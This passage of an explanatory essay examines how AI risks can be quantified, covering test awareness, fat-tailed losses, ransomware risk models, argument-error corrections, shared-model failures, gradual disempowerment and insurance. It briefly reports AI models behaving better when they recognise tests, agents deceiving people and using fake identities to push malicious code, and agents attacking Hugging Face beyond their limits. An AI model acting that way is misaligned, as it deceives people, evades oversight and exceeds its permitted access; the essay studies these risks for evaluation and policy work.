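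Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it takes it to be a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured failure rate will be 0.01%. If it mistakes 5% of real use for a test, the actual rate will be 0.95%, or 95 times as high. A record of 1,000 clean test runs would include only about ten that the model took to be real. Ten clean runs give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate in such situations, and more tests of the same kind would barely help.

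This example is close to a worst case. The model that labelled the transcripts had an easier job than a model in the middle of a task, because it was a fresh copy that saw each transcript in full and was asked a direct question. Models mentioned being tested much less often in their written reasoning, in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 0.018% in real use. Williams and colleagues found that awareness of being tested affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations, but they didn't measure how much it changed the failure rate.

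Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. AISI doesn't know how strongly its agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. If an agent treats the people it deceives as part of a game, the test may overstate how often it would deceive people it believed were real. The same doubt applies to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. A developer can't correct a test result for this effect without knowing whether recognising the test makes the model behave better or worse.

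Replaying real conversations avoids much of the problem. Williams and colleagues measured signs of test awareness in three ways, and in replays all three were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use. Agents are harder to replay because they open files, run programs and contact other services. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of these tools. When this model had the original conversation, the code and past tool responses, a judge comparing real and simulated transcripts mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

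But ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do serious harm. To find out what it would do with such a chance, a tester usually has to construct the situation, and models recognise constructed situations as tests most easily. Realistic tests are therefore more useful for common, minor failures than for rare, severe ones.

### How large the losses might be

Even a correct failure rate says nothing about how much harm each failure does. Suppose that AI systems cause ten incidents a year with losses above $1 million, and that these losses follow a power law. The table shows how the sizes depend on the tail index α:

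| Tail index α | Average loss | Loss exceeded once in 10 years | Loss exceeded once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | $4.6 million | $22 million |
| 2 | $2 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1 | infinite | $100 million | $10 billion |

Every row has the same number of incidents, so measuring the losses would help in choosing between the rows, but counting incidents more accurately would not. With 100 accurately measured losses, the standard error of α is about a tenth of α, which is small enough to tell α = 1 from α = 2. With ten losses, it is about a third of α, so an estimate of 2 would be compatible with both 1 and 3.

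Databases of AI incidents are a poor source for estimating failure rates. They draw largely on news reports, and most entries don't give a loss in money. The number of entries rises when AI causes more harm, but also when more people use it or journalists pay more attention to it. Without knowing how often people used the systems, nobody can calculate a rate from the entries. The databases are still useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen.

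News coverage can also distort the tail. If the chance that an incident gets reported rises with the square root of the loss, the reported losses will have a tail index 0.5 lower than the true one. Losses with a true index of 1.5, which have a finite average, would then appear to have an index of 1 and an infinite average. If victims hide their largest losses to protect their reputations, the reported index will instead be too high.

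Losses from cyberattacks are a better comparison, because insurers and companies have put a cost on many of them and they involve software that many firms share. A White House assessment put the damage from NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, at more than $10 billion. An estimate of the average cyber loss depends heavily on whether the record includes an event of that size. It also depends on what counts as one loss. Recording each affected company separately turns one enormous loss into many moderate ones, but an insurer that covers hundreds of those companies has to plan for the enormous one.

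AI losses could well have a fat tail for the same reason, since a flaw in a widely used model can affect many users at once. But we can't use cyber data to estimate the tail index for AI, because past attacks mostly reflect what human attackers wanted and could do. AI changes both how many attacks someone can carry out and what an attack requires. The largest AI loss may also come from a kind of failure that hasn't yet caused any loss.

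AISI has found no real-world harm from its agents' 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, until a human maintainer refused. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. A database of losses would record the malicious code attempt as zero, regardless of how many computers the code could have reached.

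## When a catastrophic AI risk can be given a defensible number

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a quantile, so an estimate has to come from a model of how the harm would happen. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that such a model needs both a causal scenario, which sets out every step from a source of danger to the harm, and an estimate of the likelihood of each step and the size of the harm. Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities are only an input, because they measure what an AI system can do and not the harm people would suffer.

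An event tree, one of the standard tools, starts from a single event and follows its possible consequences. Suppose a developer releases a model that writes very convincing phishing messages. There might be a 50% chance that criminals build an attack around it, then a 20% chance that existing defences miss the attack, and then a 5% chance that it disables critical infrastructure. The probability of that outcome is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 200. These percentages are invented, but in a real analysis an expert would have to estimate the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened.

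Nuclear engineers combine such trees with known failure rates for a plant's components, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that a modern AI model has no separate components with known failure rates, and that retraining can change how it behaves. They therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and to record their evidence and assumptions. Bands avoid false precision, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three lies between one in a million and one in a thousand.

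Touzet and colleagues also look at how other industries use risk models. They write that such models have been shown to reduce risk in finance, and cite Philippe Jorion, who defended VaR against Taleb. Finance is an awkward example because VaR models failed there in 2008.

### From ten criminal groups to $102 million

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from simple phishing to espionage by states. One covers ransomware attacks on companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million a year. The attackers steal a company's files, encrypt the originals and demand payment. Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly harm without AI:

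1. **Groups.** They assumed 200 organised groups of about ten people each. They kept the 40% that target companies of this size, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those that get in through flaws in software exposed to the internet. That leaves about 10.
2. **Attempts.** Three rough methods gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year for each group. They chose 200, giving most weight to the lowest figure, which reflects how many attacks a group has the staff to carry out.
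3. **Success.** An attack has nine steps that can fail, with chances of success between 50% and 90%. Multiplied together, they give 6.4%.
4. **Damage.** The average ransom is $165,000, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay $550,000. Recovery costs another $650,000, for a total of about $0.8 million.

The estimate is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

To add AI, Murray and colleagues asked how each input would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular hacking task. No data link test scores to the success of real attacks, so they relied on judgement, as does the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for the ransomware model. For all nine models, Murray and colleagues also used five simulated experts, each of which was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing a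 different character. With the simulated experts' answers, the ransomware model gives these yearly losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve every test task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $102 million and the $103 million are not comparable, because one is the product of the most likely inputs and the other is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. Their closeness therefore doesn't mean that AI makes no difference. The human experts expected AI to increase the harm much more than the simulated experts did, sometimes over ten times as much.

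Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They checked their estimate of harm without AI against outside data. If all ransomware criminals earned as much as those in the model, they would collect about $600 million a year, and the research firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The two figures are close given such rough inputs, but the check covers only ransom payments, which make up a fifth of the estimated harm, and only in an ordinary year.

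### Where the estimate assumes too much

The experts estimated the chance of each of the nine steps given success in the one before, so multiplying those chances doesn't by itself assume independence. But the simulation does treat the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage as independent for a given expert and level of AI, because it draws each one separately. Suppose that in one year out of ten, a serious flaw in common software makes both attempts and the success rate four times as high as usual. Over all years, each then averages 1.3 times its usual level, and multiplying the averages gives 1.69 times the usual harm. The true average is 2.5 times the usual harm, because harm in the bad year is 16 times the usual level.

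Attackers also learn from failed attempts, as Touzet and colleagues note, so a model that treats attempts as independent will understate the risk of an eventual breach. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one breach in 100 independent attempts is 9.5%. If the chance of success instead rises by 0.1 percentage points with every attempt, reaching 10% on the last, the chance of at least one breach is 99.5%.

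The model's estimate holds only if conditions stay roughly stable, but ransomware changes quickly. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment rose to 2.6 times its previous level in one year and halved in a later one. Murray and colleagues left out any response by defenders. They also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so the estimate would be too high if safeguards work. What the best AI could do in late 2025 was also a poor predictor of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

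The simulation's weakest part is its treatment of large losses. It draws damage per attack from a distribution with a fixed maximum, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the true distribution probably has a fat tail. If every successful attack costs at least $0.3 million and losses follow a power law with a tail index of 1.2, the average loss is $1.8 million. Counting every loss above $3 million as exactly $3 million lowers the average to $0.85 million. This cap affects only 6% of attacks but removes more than half of the expected loss.

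The 95th percentile in the table describes how unsure the experts are about the average yearly harm. It is easy to misread as a kind of VaR, but it doesn't measure how bad a single year could be. Even an expert who knew the average exactly would expect some years to be far worse than average.

The simulated experts reintroduce the problem of model monoculture. Five characters played by one language model will share most of its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. In two of the nine scenarios, their estimates implied that AI would *reduce* the harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' uncertainty ranges, which were narrower and more symmetric than those in the estimates without AI. The average fell partly because the upper tail had shrunk.

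### Correcting for a flawed argument

A risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a million, there is a 1% chance that its argument is wrong, and the risk is one in a thousand if so:

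0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is about 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the possibility of error. If the report had found a risk of one in a billion, the total would still be about 10 in a million. Once an estimate is this low, refining the calculation barely changes the total. The table shows what does change it, for a reported risk of one in a million.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Risk if wrong: 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
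|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 in a million | 2 in a million | 11 in a million |
| 1% | 2 in a million | 11 in a million | 101 in a million |
| 10% | 11 in a million | 101 in a million | 1,001 in a million |

A 1% chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Serious flaws can also go unretracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

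Ord and colleagues split the chance that an argument is sound into the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model applies it properly, and that the calculations are correct. If those chances are 98%, 90% and 99%, the argument has an 87% chance of being sound. When banks used the price history of AAA corporate bonds for super-senior tranches, the error was in the model, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed it.

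A second argument helps most if it would fail for different reasons than the first. If two arguments both support the one-in-a-million figure and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, both are wrong 0.01% of the time, and the estimated risk falls from 11 to about 1.1 in a million. If they share assumptions, so that both are wrong 0.2% of the time, it falls only to about 3 in a million.

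The risk if the argument is wrong is usually a guess, and anyone can make a technology look dangerous by guessing high, so the corrected figure is no more objective than the original. But the formula is still useful for exposing unsupported claims of safety. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, at less than 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number, even if the collider is perfectly safe. Goldman's 25-standard-deviation days implied a similarly unsupportable probability. In the one-in-a-million example, if the catastrophe happened, there would be a 91% chance that the argument had been wrong.

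Correcting for the chance that a report is wrong matters much less when its estimate is high. If a report puts a risk at 10% and has a 1% chance of being wrong, the corrected figure lies between 9.9% and 10.9%. A 10% estimate of catastrophe from AI may be badly mistaken, but a small chance of a hidden flaw is not the main reason to doubt it.

### Six conditions

A number is defensible if a critic can test it and a decision can reasonably depend on it. The banks' experience suggests six conditions:

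1. **The process is stable over the period the estimate covers.** Default models fitted to loans from before 2001 failed once lenders stopped checking what investors couldn't see.
2. **Losses have a known limit, or there are enough large ones to estimate the tail.** UBS had no recorded losses on its super-senior tranches until it was too late.
3. **Somebody has measured how failures depend on one another, or has set a limit on it.** Without a measurement, the only safe assumption is that they all happen together.
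4. **The number stays accurate when people act on it.** VaR limits could force many banks to sell together, and they encouraged traders to look for risks that VaR missed.
5. **Results arrive in time to correct the forecast.** A one-day VaR met this condition. The one-year default charge at the 99.9% level doesn't.
6. **Other estimates exist that don't share the same data and assumptions.** Three rating agencies with versions of one copula model amounted to little more than one opinion.

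An estimate can be useful even if it doesn't fully meet every condition. Daily VaR for actively traded shares never fully met the first or fourth, yet it was a useful guide to ordinary losses. UBS's tranches failed nearly all six. The table applies the conditions to four kinds of AI risk.

| Condition | A defined failure with many trials | AI-enabled cyber losses | Failure of a widely shared model | Gradual loss of human influence |
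|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable process | Until the model or its use changes | For a year at most | Until the next update | No |
| Limit or known tail | Often | Ordinary losses only | A limit, if users are known | No |
| Dependence | Testable | Partly known | Assume all users fail together | Strong but unmeasured |
| Accurate in use | Mostly | Attackers adapt | A low figure invites more reliance | Doubtful |
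| Checkable in time | Yes | Ordinary losses only | Short outages only | No |
| Independent estimates | Feasible | Few | Few | None that data can test |

### Defined failures and cyber losses

Suppose a hospital group uses one fixed version of a model to summarise patients' notes. Each month, doctors check a random 10,000 summaries and find 20 that leave out an allergy. The error rate is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12% to 0.31%, which is a better estimate than most banks had for their trading risk. The group can test this estimate against next month's sample and have a second team repeat the check.

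The sample does not show how often a missing allergy leads to a death, or whether an update could introduce the same error everywhere, so it does not provide an estimate of catastrophic risk. If a failure is too rare to appear in any test, the developer can only put an upper bound on its rate.

AI-enabled cyber losses are harder to quantify, but some numbers are defensible. An estimate of next year's ransom payments to within a factor of ten or so can be checked against the actual payments. Murray and colleagues' figures may also help show which step of an attack is most worth blocking. An estimate of the loss that cybercrime would exceed once in 200 years is not defensible, because it depends on the tail of the loss distribution, which nobody can estimate from a few years of data, and on attackers whose tools may change within months.

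### Failure of a widely shared model

When many firms share a model, the size of a loss is easier to defend than its probability. Suppose 10,000 firms rely on one model and each would lose up to $50,000 a day without it. A three-day outage would cost them up to $1.5 billion. This estimate doesn't depend on the probability of an outage or the correlation between firms, since all of them lose the model at once.

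This risk doesn't show up in the average loss. Suppose each of the 10,000 firms has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The expected total loss is $100 million a year whether or not they share a model. If the failures are independent, the total would exceed about $130 million in only one year in a thousand. If every failure comes from a flaw in the shared model, the firms would together lose $10 billion in one year in a hundred and nothing in the others. They would then have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a loss, despite the shared flaw.

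The calculation requires knowing which firms use the model, and often nobody has that information. Regulators could collect it by requiring firms to report which models they depend on, which would improve the estimate more than another attempt to guess the probability. The calculation also works better for an outage, which everyone notices, than for subtly wrong answers. If an update causes a model to approve loans slightly too easily, losses grow until somebody finds the problem, which could take days or years.

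### Gradual loss of human influence

Structural risks are the furthest from anything VaR could measure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system attempting a takeover. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike, and partly because they need human work. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending, much of it paid for with wages, is about 70% of GDP.

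If AI becomes cheaper and better at most work, firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Wages then provide a shrinking share of spending and tax revenue. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies have more money to influence the state. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with humanity permanently unable to direct its own future, and perhaps unable to meet its basic needs.

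On this account, the usual measures could look excellent throughout. GDP could grow quickly and people could become richer while a growing share of the economy served purposes no human had chosen. VaR failed in a somewhat similar way before 2007, when it did not show the danger building up in mortgage securities.

One objection to this argument is that people might keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies or by voting for redistribution. Another is that governments have restricted profitable technologies before. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay rich for a long time, but doubt that this would preserve their power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will be uninterrupted. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt.

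Kulveit and colleagues set out their case in six claims. A reader who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion a 53% chance, while a reader who gives each claim 70% should give the conclusion 12%. Both readers are being reasonable, and no existing data could settle their disagreement, because history has no period in which states and economies could do without human labour.

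Feedback makes the estimate even less stable. Suppose people lose 5% of their influence over the economy, and each loss causes further losses elsewhere that are 60% as large. The total loss is 5%/(1 − 0.6), or 12.5%. If the further losses are 90% as large, the total is 50%. Nobody has measured how large the further losses would be, and "influence" has no agreed unit. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as a non-linear risk involving many AI systems. It traces a pathway in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to live. A pathway diagram like that can show where to intervene without any probabilities.

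Governments can still measure parts of the process, such as labour's share of income, the share of tax that comes from wages, and how many official decisions people actually review. If labour's share fell from 60% to 50% within five years, governments would have good reason to act, whatever probability anyone had given to disaster. But an indicator can become a target. For example, a rule that rewards firms for human review could lead them to employ thousands of reviewers who approve everything they see.

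### Are weak numbers better than none?

People often have to decide before good evidence exists. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this case with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch, though they had no large trials to draw on. In such cases, doing nothing is also a choice, and rough, disputed probabilities are all anyone has. A regulator who refuses to estimate a risk must still allow the technology or stop it, and allowing it with no further safeguards treats the risk as if it were close to zero.

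Explicit numbers also make disagreement more useful. A critic of the ransomware estimate who thinks attackers get into a network 90% of the time, not 60%, can see that this raises the estimated harm from $102 million to about $154 million. Two people who both call a risk "high" may never discover that their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Touzet and colleagues add that numbers help people compare scenarios and find the uncertainties most worth reducing.

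The case against weak numbers is that people give too much weight to figures, especially precise ones, as Touzet and colleagues themselves warn. If UBS's systems had given no figure for the risk of the super-senior tranches, instead of one close to zero, people at the bank might have asked more questions about them.

A limit on estimated harm gives the people who produce the estimate a reason to keep it low. Suppose a regulator allows any AI system with an estimated harm below $100 million a year, and one system's true figure is $150 million. If estimates typically miss by a factor of three in either direction, a single honest estimate will fall below the limit 36% of the time. A developer who can choose among ten independent estimates will find at least one that passes 99% of the time, even if all ten were made in good faith.

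A rough estimate is good enough for deciding what to study or which safeguard to add first, because a mistake there wastes some money and effort, but it is not good enough to justify removing a safeguard. A sensible rule would let rough estimates justify tightening a limit but not relaxing it, much as the Basel output floor restricts how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirements. The drawback is that useful systems may face stricter rules than they need, and their developers would have to produce better evidence to get those rules loosened.

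### Ranges, stress scenarios and hard limits

A range is enough when every value in it leads to the same decision. The estimated harm from ransomware with the AI of late 2025 ranges from $9 million to $1.75 billion a year. A safeguard that halves this harm and costs $4 million a year is worth buying at either end of the range. If it cost $100 million a year, it would be worth buying at the top of the range but not at the bottom, so the range wouldn't be enough to decide whether to buy it. Even this range is too narrow, because it leaves out the fat tail and much of the disagreement with the human experts.

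Stress scenarios, such as the three-day outage, don't need a probability, but they do need someone to choose a severe enough event. Banks that wrote their own scenarios chose mild ones, so an AI developer shouldn't pick the only scenario its system has to survive. When a risk factor has too few real prices, the Basel rules can make a bank assume the maximum possible loss. A similar rule could make an AI developer with no evidence about a failure plan for the worst outcome that the system's access allows.

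Hard limits reduce the damage AI agents can do. If each agent can spend at most $1,000 a day, 10,000 agents can't spend more than $10 million a day, however closely their failures are linked. We can calculate that maximum without estimating a tail index or correlations. But it covers only money the agents spend directly, and an agent that deletes a hospital's records could do far more damage without spending anything.

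Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine fixed requirements with probabilities. They want the same approach for AI, but acknowledge that developers can't yet give strong guarantees about models whose inner workings they don't understand. Limiting what a system can reach is more practical, but these limits can also fail, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face. The formula for model error applies to limits as well as estimates, so a developer has to consider how likely a limit is to fail and what would happen if it did.

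### What insurers will and won't price

Insurers lose their own money when they underestimate a risk, which makes their decisions useful evidence. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered policies that pay when an AI system misses an agreed level of performance. These policies are close to the hospital example, with a defined failure, many trials and a maximum payout.

The maximum payout matters a great deal. Suppose each loss is at least $1 million and the insurer pays up to $10 million. The average payment is $1.9 million with a tail index of 2 and $3.3 million with an index of 1, and the insurer can charge enough to cover either. Without the maximum, the average payment would be $2 million with an index of 2 and infinite with an index of 1. The price of AI insurance therefore provides little information about losses above the policy's limit, where a catastrophe would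 fall.

Other insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, has required cyber policies since 2023 to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. Insurers have particular reason to fear a single event that produces claims from thousands of customers on the same day, because selling more policies doesn't protect them against it.

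When many insurers exclude a risk, this suggests that they can't agree on a price that customers would pay, and it should make a regulator suspicious of a developer who claims to know the probability precisely. It doesn't prove that the risk is large. Insurers may lack data, or worry that the customers who most want cover are the most careless. Some exclude a risk from general policies so that they can sell separate cover for it.

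Catastrophe bonds can cover larger losses. Investors receive a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined event occurs. The insurer Beazley arranged the first one for cyber risk in January 2023, for $45 million. Some researchers have proposed similar bonds for AI, in which developers would pay the interest and the investors' money would go to victims after a disaster.

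The price of such a bond would give some indication of how likely investors think a disaster is. If they receive 8% a year above the safe rate and would lose everything in a disaster, they probably think the chance of one is below 8% a year, since they also want a reward for taking the risk. But many would rely on the same few modelling firms to estimate that chance. The price would also leave out the very worst outcomes, because investors have no reason to demand extra interest for a disaster that would make money worthless.

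A bond also needs an event that both sides can recognise, such as insured losses above $5 billion from one AI failure. A severe cyberattack or the failure of a shared model could qualify, but a gradual loss of human influence could not, because there would be no single day on which investors had to pay.
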